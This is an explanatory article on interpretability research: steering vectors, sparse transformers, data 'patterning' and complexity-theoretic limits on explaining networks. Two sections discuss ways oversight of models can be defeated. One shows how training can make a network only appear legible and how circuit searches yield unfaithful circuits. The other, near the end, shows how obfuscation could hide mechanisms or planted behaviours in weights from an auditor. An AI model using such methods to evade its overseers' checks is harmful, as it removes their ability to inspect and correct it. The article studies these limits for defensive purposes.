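The plain difference of averages did worst, gaining little and greatly reducing fluency. A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly, but reduced relevance more than four times as much as the prompt did. In other languages, most methods still produced the concept but strayed further from the instruction.

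A-PSR comes from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains edits to imitate the effect of a prompt. That paper reports that such edits compare favourably with prompting on AxBench, an earlier benchmark, though prompting remains better for complex instructions. Yang and colleagues also found that A-PSR beats prompting by AxBench's standards. Their overall verdict differs because AxBench counts only relevance and fluency as side effects, while their combined score weights eleven measures equally. An engineer who cares more about some of these measures than others could reasonably prefer a different method.

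Steering still has an advantage over prompting, because engineers can adjust its strength continuously. Yang and colleagues found that steering at low strengths also improved results on some unrelated measures. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these improvements, which suggests that they came from overlapping concepts and not from disturbing the model in general.

### Side effects nobody has listed

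Of the four tests, activation steering does well on naming who steers. The steerer is an engineer with access to the activations, a set of contrasting texts and enough computing time to try several steering strengths. Steering can also fail, as it did in most of the attempts Fan and colleagues recorded. Anyone with the same access can measure the intended effect.

Side effects are harder to check. A strict definition would fix a set of prompts $D$ and a list of properties $m_i$ that the edit should leave alone, and require

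$$|m_i(f'(x)) - m_i(f(x))| \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } x \in D$$

where $f$ is the original model, $f'$ is the steered one and $\varepsilon_i$ is the permitted change. For a linear reading $w_i$ at the edited layer, the engineer can calculate the change without running the model. It is $\alpha\, w_i^\top v$ on every prompt. The engineer can also remove it, by subtracting from $v$ the part that lies along $w_i$. To protect the reading $w = (0, 1)$, for instance, the formality vector (2, 1) becomes (2, 0). This keeps the reading fixed at that layer, but later layers are not linear, and their behaviour may still change.

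The published measurements are averages, so they can't establish the strict condition. An average loss of relevance of 0.48 could mean a moderate loss on every prompt or a complete loss on some of them. Random testing can also miss rare side effects. The feedback guarantees don't limit side effects, because they bound only the error in the feature being steered.

Non-identifiability could help reduce side effects. If many vectors steer formality equally well, an engineer can choose the one that does the least damage to knowledge, fluency and any other properties they check. But two vectors that look equally good on all of those properties may still differ on one that nobody thought to check.

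## Can training produce internals chosen in advance?

Developers edit activations after training has determined a network's internals. They could instead intervene during training, by restricting the form those internals can take or by choosing data that favours one algorithm over another.

### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, most neurons connect to every number in the residual stream, so tracing a computation means following thousands of connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, removed nearly all of these connections. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept from 100%. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is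 nonzero.

To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other single activations) that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average value. These nodes and the nonzero weights connecting them form a circuit, whose size is the number of those weights. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

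The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. To use invented numbers, if the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is above it, and one gives 0.1, which is below. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit closes it with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found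 it in the complete model. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this a "terrible cost". He also considers having to train a special model a downside, but accepts it to get clean circuits.

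Developers are therefore unlikely to build a leading model this way, so Gao and colleagues tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations from one to the other. Training rewarded the pair for predicting text well even when a run started in one model and finished in the other. When the researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type activation from double to single and translated the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models. A successful edit is also limited evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way, since different vectors can steer a model equally well.

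### Reading single weights

Small circuits explain how a model does chosen tasks, but a weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters on any text like the training data. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for those places, such as "after a verb of speech".

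To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. Restoring it there had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, which excludes a rule that always applies. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule kept working on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
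|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse story-writing model | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. Even when a weight has a rule, the rule describes only when the weight matters, not what it contributes.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricted activations instead of weights. Its five-layer model writes children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but for each token it keeps only the eight most active and sets the rest to zero. The neurons' combined output is therefore exactly the sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

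A language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new examples. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicts text equally well and 67% for neurons in a dense model of the same width. Guessing would score 50%. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to preserve at least 95% of the probability of the model's chosen word. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

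The extra width needed to make do with fewer active neurons seems modest. A formula fitted to 35 models suggests that reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. However, these models were all small, and the exact sum covers only one layer of neurons at a time, not how attention and later layers use the result.

Because the true vectors are known, researchers can also use this model to test other interpretability tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to recover the vectors from one layer's output. Its average score was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the whole layer instead of only reconstructing its output, scored 0.71. Both tools were given the correct numbers of total and active features, which researchers don't know for an ordinary model.

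### A distribution over weights

Sparsity restricts the form of a network's internals, but training still determines which algorithm they implement. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) try to choose the algorithm by changing the training data. Their method comes from singular learning theory, which applies Bayesian statistics to models where many weight settings compute the same function.

Instead of one trained network, the theory considers every possible setting of the weights $w$ and gives each a probability:

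$$p(w) \propto e^{-n\beta L(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

Here $L(w)$ is the average loss, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\beta$ determines how strongly a poor fit counts against a setting, and $\varphi(w)$ is the probability of the setting $w$ before seeing any data. Settings that fit the data well are the most probable.

The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a solution. When $\epsilon$ is very small, halving it divides the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's by $2^\lambda$. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, these settings form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ halves the area and $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the second weight has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving $\epsilon$ divides the area by $\sqrt{2}$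 and $\lambda = 1/2$.

When two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient occupies more of the probable region. If the coefficients differ by 1 and there are 1,000 examples, the odds in its favour are about 1,000 to 1, ignoring smaller terms. Gradient descent doesn't draw its weights from this distribution, so using these odds to predict training requires a further assumption, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

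An observable is any function of the weights chosen to measure structure. One example is how much the loss rises as the weights of a single attention head vary and all the others stay fixed. A susceptibility gives the rate at which an observable's average changes when one kind of training data gets slightly more weight. For an observable $\phi$ and a training example with loss $\ell$, it is

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell - L)$$

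The minus sign appears because giving the example more weight makes settings that do badly on it less probable. If $\phi$ is high at those settings, its average falls. Researchers can estimate the covariance by sampling weights close to those of one trained network, without retraining it for every possible change to the data.

### Solving for the data

With several observables and several kinds of data, the susceptibilities form a matrix. A small change $dh$ in the data weights changes the observables by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. Patterning starts from the desired change and solves for the data:

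$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse. This is the ordinary inverse if one exists. Otherwise it gives the smallest change in the data that gets as close as possible to the target.

Suppose there are two observables, one for each row, and two kinds of data, one for each column:

$$\chi = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \chi^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

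To raise the first observable by 1 and leave the second unchanged, we multiply $\chi^{-1}$ by (1, 0) and get (0.5, 0). Raising the first data weight by 0.5 moves the first observable by $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ and the second by 0. To raise only the second observable by 1, we have to change both weights, because the second kind of data affects both observables. The solution is (−0.5, 1), where lowering the first weight cancels the second weight's effect on the first observable.

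Training cannot reach some targets. If the rows were (2, 1) and (4, 2), the second observable would always move twice as far as the first, so no choice of data could move only one of them. For a target of (1, 0), the pseudoinverse would give a data change that produces (0.2, 0.4). Similarly, an operator who can slide a cart but not speed it up cannot reach every combination of position and speed.

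### Growing or suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tested patterning on a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. Such models learn an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" has appeared before, the circuit raises the probability of "cat" after the next "the". The researchers measured how each head responded to individual training tokens and found that the second-strongest pattern in these responses separated the induction circuit from the rest of the model. They then multiplied the loss on the tokens most associated with the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models at each setting.

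The circuit almost entirely failed to form with a multiplier of 0, and formed earlier and more strongly with a multiplier of 2 or 4. Models with normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

Besides affecting the circuit, removing the tokens' influence changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. All three altered settings did worse on ordinary text than normal training. The measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. Someone who already knew what the circuit does might have guessed that removing repeated text would suppress it.

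### Choosing between two rules

The second experiment is harder to explain by guesswork. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested. The training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((", so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The omitted strings show which rule it learned, because only a network that compares counts would accept them.

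Wang and Murfet measured how training examples affect the learning coefficient of each solution. Under simplifying assumptions, the patterning equation weights each example by the difference between its two susceptibilities. The examples that most raised the coefficient of the nesting solution were "almost nested", correct apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end. Those selected to make counting harder were "almost equal", with numbers of opening and closing parentheses that differ by two. Both rules reject both kinds of example, so neither kind reveals the right answer on the omitted strings.

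They added many such examples to the training data and trained 100 networks on each version.

| Training data | Coefficient of nesting solution | Coefficient of counting solution | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | — | — | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" | Rose | Hardly changed | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" | Fell substantially | Fell slightly | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count, although near misses might be expected to teach the nesting rule. The "almost equal" strings shifted networks towards nesting, as intended, but they should have done so by raising the coefficient of the counting solution. Instead, they lowered both coefficients, especially that of nesting.

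The researchers suggest that the change was too large for a linear approximation. They had replaced about 18% of the training data in the first case and a third or more in the second. In the two-by-two example, suppose the first observable responds to the first data weight $h$ as $2h - h^2$. The slope at zero is still 2, but increasing $h$ from zero to 0.5 raises the observable by 0.75 instead of 1, and increasing it to 2 leaves the observable unchanged. Measuring again during training and adjusting the data in small steps might help, but Wang and Murfet have so far changed the data only once, at the start.

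### One matrix for reading and steering

Control theory uses different matrices for reading a system and steering it, but patterning uses a single matrix, $\chi$, for both. A row of $\chi$ helps read the network by showing which data an observable responds to, and the inverse of $\chi$ helps steer it by showing which data would change the observable.

The two uses also fail in the same cases. If some combination of observables changes by only 0.01 for each unit of change in the data, moving it by 1 takes a data change of 100 units, far outside the range where the approximation holds. That combination is hard to read too, because a small measurement error can be larger than the response.

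However, the matrix covers only the chosen observables. A learning coefficient is a single number, and two different algorithms can have the same one. In the parentheses experiment, the researchers knew which solution each coefficient belonged to because they already had networks that had learned each rule. A developer who wants to prevent a dangerous algorithm may have no example of it to measure.

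Reaching a structural target also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. In the parentheses task, the omitted strings provided a direct test of behaviour, but no such test exists for a vague property like honesty. Wang and Murfet say the link from observables to safety needs further study. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether susceptibilities can be used to identify the change in training data needed to produce a target change in behaviour.

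### Could a network only look legible?

Training a network to score well on a measure of legibility may improve the score without making the network more legible. Suppose the measure is the total size of the activations, on the theory that smaller activations leave less to explain. In a ReLU network, training can shrink all of a layer's activations by a factor of 100 and multiply the outgoing weights by 100. This improves the layer's score a hundredfold without changing the network's outputs.

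Exact zeros close this loophole, because zero times any weight is still zero. Korznikov and colleagues chose a hard limit on the number of active neurons partly for this reason. An earlier design, SoLU, only made neurons less likely to be active together, and its creators noted that this could hide mixed meanings in weak activations instead of removing them.

Even when many of a model's weights are exactly zero, the circuits that researchers extract from it can be misleading. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. He then had the search algorithm look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, which was to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". The algorithm found a circuit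 of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Apparently, switching off the right parts of a network can create an ability that the network never used.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target on the original sentences, but many of those circuits used the second name and failed on the same-gender sentences.

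Drori's evidence is about the search for circuits, and he doesn't take it to show that sparse training itself is a mistake. His evidence also doesn't overturn the bracket result, where a prediction from the circuit held in the complete model. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing their circuits badly damages performance, but they acknowledge that the circuits fail stricter tests, such as replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with any value they normally take. In a reply to Drori, another researcher proposes letting an adversary choose which omitted nodes to switch off, so that a circuit can't rely on a convenient combination.

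Training can also cause the tools that explain models to give wrong explanations. Cross-layer transcoders imitate many layers of a model with one set of sparse features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model whose computation was known, and found that they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The replacement matches the model's behaviour but obscures how the model produces it.

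The closest evidence about training a network itself comes from Somani's small transformer, which stopped using an inserted program after further training. The program was still in the model and perfectly legible, but it no longer explained anything the model did. None of these studies trained a language model directly on a circuit-size score, so nobody knows how strongly such training would favour networks that only look legible.

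A developer could train on one measure and keep another for the final check, but the second measure can become a target too. Suppose an illegible network passes the final check 5% of the time. If a developer trains 20 such networks and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%.

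## Which limits on legibility are theorems?

Some of the difficulty in reading networks may disappear as tools improve. But complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, can show that a question is hard to answer with any possible tool. The proofs depend on a few unproven assumptions that almost all researchers accept.

### Classes of difficulty

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size 100, $n^3$ steps is a million, whereas $2^n$ steps is about $10^{30}$. NP is the class where every "yes" has a short certificate that someone can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true, and the certificate is a setting that works. coNP is the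 class where every "no" has such a certificate. $\Sigma_2^P$ includes both NP and coNP, and consists of questions of the form "is there an $X$ that works for every $Y$?" The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many settings make a formula true.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. If P and NP differ, as nearly everyone believes, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem.

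### The cost of explaining one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. They studied three questions about a model's decision:

- Smallest change: what is the fewest inputs we can flip to reverse the decision?
- Smallest sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are?
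- Completions: if we fix some inputs, how many settings of the rest give a "yes"?

They compared perceptrons, which output "yes" when a weighted sum reaches a threshold, with decision diagrams and multilayer ReLU networks. A decision diagram tests one input at a time, like a decision tree whose branches can merge.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
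| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Take a perceptron that answers "yes" when

$$3x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 \ge 2$$

On the input (1,1,0), the sum is 5, and it can fall by up to 3 without changing the answer. Flipping $x_1$ would lower it by 3, flipping $x_2$ by 2 and flipping $x_3$ by 1. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we fix the inputs in that order until the rest can no longer change the answer. With $x_1$ fixed, the others can lower the sum by at most 3, so $x_1$ alone is sufficient. Fixing $x_2$ and $x_3$ also guarantees a "yes", and neither can be left out, but that set is larger.

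This method takes little more than sorting the inputs, even for a perceptron with thousands of them. It fails for multilayer networks because the effect of one input can depend on the others. In the XOR network, turning on $x_1$ raises the output if $x_2$ is off and lowers it if $x_2$ is on, so no single ranking of the inputs works.

ReLU neurons can also imitate logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ computes "not $x$" and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$", so we can turn any logical formula into a network of similar size. Suppose such a network outputs 0 on some input. The empty set of fixed inputs is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the formula is always false, so a fast way to check sufficient reasons would solve satisfiability.

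Barceló and colleagues use these results to define legibility. They call one class of models more interpretable than another on a given question if the question falls in a lower complexity class for the first. By this definition, perceptrons and decision diagrams are both more interpretable than multilayer networks on most of the questions, but neither is always more interpretable than the other. Perceptrons and multilayer networks are equally interpretable on counting completions, though a fast algorithm can approximate the count for perceptrons and, under standard assumptions, none can for multilayer networks. In a finer analysis that limits the number of digits in each weight and makes a further unproven assumption, the smallest-change question is harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones.

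The definition specifies the reader exactly, as a polynomial-time algorithm, and it comes with proofs. A sufficient reason also covers every setting of the remaining inputs, including untested ones. However, the definition ranks classes of models, so it can't be used to test an individual network. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the chosen questions, and they don't claim that it captures what people mean by interpretability.

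### The cost of finding a circuit

Explanations in terms of inputs don't describe a network's internals. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies similar questions about neurons. It distinguishes circuits that only have to work on certain known inputs from circuits that have to work on every possible input.

| Question about a multilayer network | Known inputs | All inputs |
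|---|---|---|
| Do some $k$ or fewer neurons reproduce the output by themselves? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Does disabling some $k$ or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does copying $k$ or fewer activations from another run reproduce that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some $k$ or fewer neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
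| Does the output survive the loss of any $k$ neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another? | P | Open |

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help with the first four. For example, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest in percentage terms as we like. Randomised algorithms that are right with high probability don't help either.

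Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, most of these questions have no algorithm whose running time grows rapidly only with a quantity that stays small in practice, such as the size of the circuit. Such an algorithm could save a lot of work. If each extra neuron in the circuit only doubled the work, finding a 10-neuron circuit in a network of 1,000 neurons might take about $2^{10} \times 1{,}000$ steps, or about a million, while trying every set of 10 neurons takes about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$. The result holds even if the number of layers is also small, so keeping networks shallow doesn't solve the problem.

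Some useful questions are tractable. If the chosen set of neurons in the fifth row is small, an algorithm can remove each combination of them and test the network on a known input. Testing it on all inputs also requires the network to have few input neurons.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a known input is also in P. Such a circuit reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron whose removal makes the output wrong. If we disable the network's neurons one by one in a fixed order, the output starts out right and, we assume, is wrong once every neuron is disabled. At some step, disabling one more neuron must therefore make the output wrong, and the neurons still active just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit. Binary search finds such a step in a million-neuron network in about 20 runs.

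All but one of the neurons in such a circuit may be unnecessary. A well-known circuit-finding algorithm by Conmy and colleagues checks components one at a time and removes each one that hardly affects the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this algorithm is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find truly minimal ones. They think this helps explain why researchers find circuits with superfluous parts. The gap between the two columns of the table may similarly help explain why some circuits work on the researcher's data but fail elsewhere.

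### Combining simple models

An ensemble, in which several models vote on the answer, can be hard to explain even when each model is easy to explain. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found that with just two linear models it is NP-hard to find the smallest change to the input that changes the answer. It is also coNP-hard to check a sufficient reason, which is a set of input features that fixes the answer whatever values the other features take. With five linear models, finding the smallest sufficient reason is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard.

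The proof for two models uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. For example, the list might be 14, 23, 31 and 47, and the total 70. One perceptron outputs "yes" if the chosen numbers add up to at least 70, and another if they add up to at most 70. Both output "yes" only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly 70, as 23 and 47 do. Each perceptron alone is easy to understand, but finding an input for which both output "yes" means solving the subset-sum problem. The problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits. With small whole numbers, an algorithm can keep a list of the totals it can reach and finish quickly.

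For ensembles of decision trees, most of the questions become tractable when the number of trees is small and fixed. Making each tree smaller doesn't help if there are many of them. Each tree sends an input to one of its leaves, so with only a few trees an algorithm can go through every combination of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while 20 such trees have $10^{40}$. A few deep trees are therefore a better choice than many shallow ones for a developer who wants explanations with guarantees.

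### Proving that an input is unnecessary

Proving that a model is more complicated than its task requires can be computationally hard. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied when someone can remove an input, such as a sensor, without changing any of a fixed system's decisions. Checking this for even one input is coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact circuit rather than a full table of decisions.

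A simplified version of the proof takes any logical formula and builds a system with one extra input, a switch. When the switch is off, the system accepts every input, and when it is on, the system accepts only inputs that make the formula true. The switch is unnecessary exactly when the formula is always true, so proving it unnecessary means proving that no input makes the formula false.

Choosing which inputs to keep can be harder still. When some combinations of inputs never occur, finding a sufficient set within a given size limit is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. For example, if two sensors always agree, we can remove either but not both, so an auditor has to choose a set and then check it.

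Simas also audited a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits. The tree reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four brightness levels. On 510 distinct test inputs, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction. Across all 4.3 billion possible inputs, the tree needs 15. Four of the blocks that looked unnecessary on the test data turned out to matter, and for each one the audit found two inputs that differ only in that block but get different predictions. (Many of the 4.3 billion inputs don't look like handwriting, so the right number for realistic images could be lower.)

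The complete audit was possible because the tree has only 121 leaves. The audit compared the regions of inputs that reach each leaf, at most 7,260 pairs, instead of running billions of inputs. Simas recommends preserving this kind of structure when building a system, because an auditor may be unable to recover it later.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is broader and covers any property of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a certain word. Unless every program has the property or none does, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property, however long the algorithm runs.

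No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever output a forbidden word. Any calculation can be built into a program that runs it and outputs the word only if the calculation finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a program outputs the word could also tell whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a fixed, finite network, because such a network always finishes after a known number of steps. If its inputs have limited length and precision, there are only finitely many, so an algorithm can answer any question about its outputs by trying them all. That could take far longer than the age of the universe, so complexity theory is more relevant than Rice's theorem. The theorem would apply to an idealised language model that could run forever and write to an unlimited memory,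 since it could imitate any program. Even then, it would cover only questions about what the model computes, not questions about mechanism, such as whether an adder computes $a + b$ first.

### Programs rewritten to be unreadable

Cryptography provides a stronger reason to doubt that one method could read every network. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing its outputs. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. According to Winer's post for ARC, most cryptographers believe that this is possible, though its security rests on unproven assumptions.

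Networks can imitate logic circuits, so someone could obfuscate a program and turn the result into a network's weights. Suppose two equally large programs add three numbers, but one computes $a + b$ first and the other computes $b + c$ first. If there is a kind of obfuscation that prevents any efficient method from telling which program the weights came from, then no efficient method can recover the original mechanism of every network from its weights alone.

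NP-hardness shows only that some difficult cases exist, whereas obfuscation would let someone deliberately turn almost any program into a difficult case. Related cryptographic results cover behaviours that someone has hidden in a network.

### Are trained networks easier?

These theorems describe the hardest cases in an unlimited family of networks, so they don't show that any particular network is unreadable. Trained networks might be among the easier cases. Satisfiability solvers often handle large practical problems despite the theoretical worst case, so Adolfi and colleagues suggest converting the NP-complete circuit questions into satisfiability problems. This doesn't work for circuits that must be sufficient on all inputs, because that question belongs to a higher complexity class.

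Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or inconsistent with each other. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a similar finding, that one standard method returns markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A network can have many equally good explanations, so two searches may disagree even if each explanation was easy to find. A poor search method can also fail on an easy problem. A better test would run an exact solver, like those researchers use to certify circuits, on trained networks of increasing size and measure how its running time grows.

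The favourable evidence comes mostly from very small networks, such as those that do modular addition. ARC's fast estimates for larger networks work on random weights, and a typical random network differs from a typical trained one. It is still unknown whether trained networks are easier in general.

Obfuscation is a greater concern for an auditor who receives weights from someone with a reason to hide something than for a developer who trains a model in the ordinary way. Nobody has shown that gradient descent obfuscates weights by accident.

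A record of training might reveal what is hidden in the weights, so ARC plans to watch networks as they learn. The idea makes sense because obfuscation hides a program's origin only from people who haven't seen earlier versions. But ARC has not yet shown that it works, so this reply has the least evidence behind it. An auditor would also need a way to confirm that the record is genuine.

### Asking for less

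The best-supported reply is to ask a weaker question, because some weaker questions have fast algorithms with proofs. The most surprising example comes from Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They replace a guarantee over every possible input with an average over a fixed dataset. In their definition, a set of inputs $S$ is sufficient if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\Pr_{z}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)\Big] \ge \delta$$

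Here $x$ and $z$ are random entries from the dataset. For a typical $x$, we measure what share of the entries that match $x$ on $S$ get the same answer as $x$.

We can try this on the perceptron from earlier, with all eight possible inputs as the dataset. It answers "yes" on five of them, so with nothing fixed, the average agreement is $(5/8)^2 + (3/8)^2 \approx 0.53$. The four inputs with $x_1 = 1$ all get "yes", so fixing $x_1 = 1$ gives an agreement of 1. Of the four with $x_1 = 0$, one gets "yes" and three get "no", so fixing $x_1 = 0$ gives an average agreement of 0.625. The average over both values of $x_1$ is 0.81.

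Fixing another input never lowers this average. An algorithm can therefore start with every input fixed and release them one at a time, keeping each release only if the average stays at or above $\delta$. If releasing an input drops the average below $\delta$, releasing it after more inputs have been released will too, so one pass is enough. The algorithm needs only the model's answers on the dataset, so it works for a neural network of any size.

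The same approach fails for a single decision. On the input (0,1,0), the perceptron answers "yes". With nothing fixed, 5 of the 8 inputs get the same answer, but with $x_1 = 0$ fixed, only 1 of the 4 remaining inputs does. Because fixing another coordinate can lower this share, a search may have to try many combinations. Bassan and colleagues prove that the single-decision version remains NP-hard for neural networks.

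The paper's fast algorithm always finds a set from which nothing more can be released, though not necessarily the smallest one. The paper also proves that fast algorithms can get within a constant factor of the smallest size.

The weaker question is easy partly because it ignores inputs outside the dataset, where the rare failures that an overseer most wants to rule out may occur. The 11 blocks in Simas's audit are an answer to the weaker question, with $\delta = 1$. They preserve the classifier's predictions on all 510 test inputs, but leave out four blocks that can change its prediction on other inputs.
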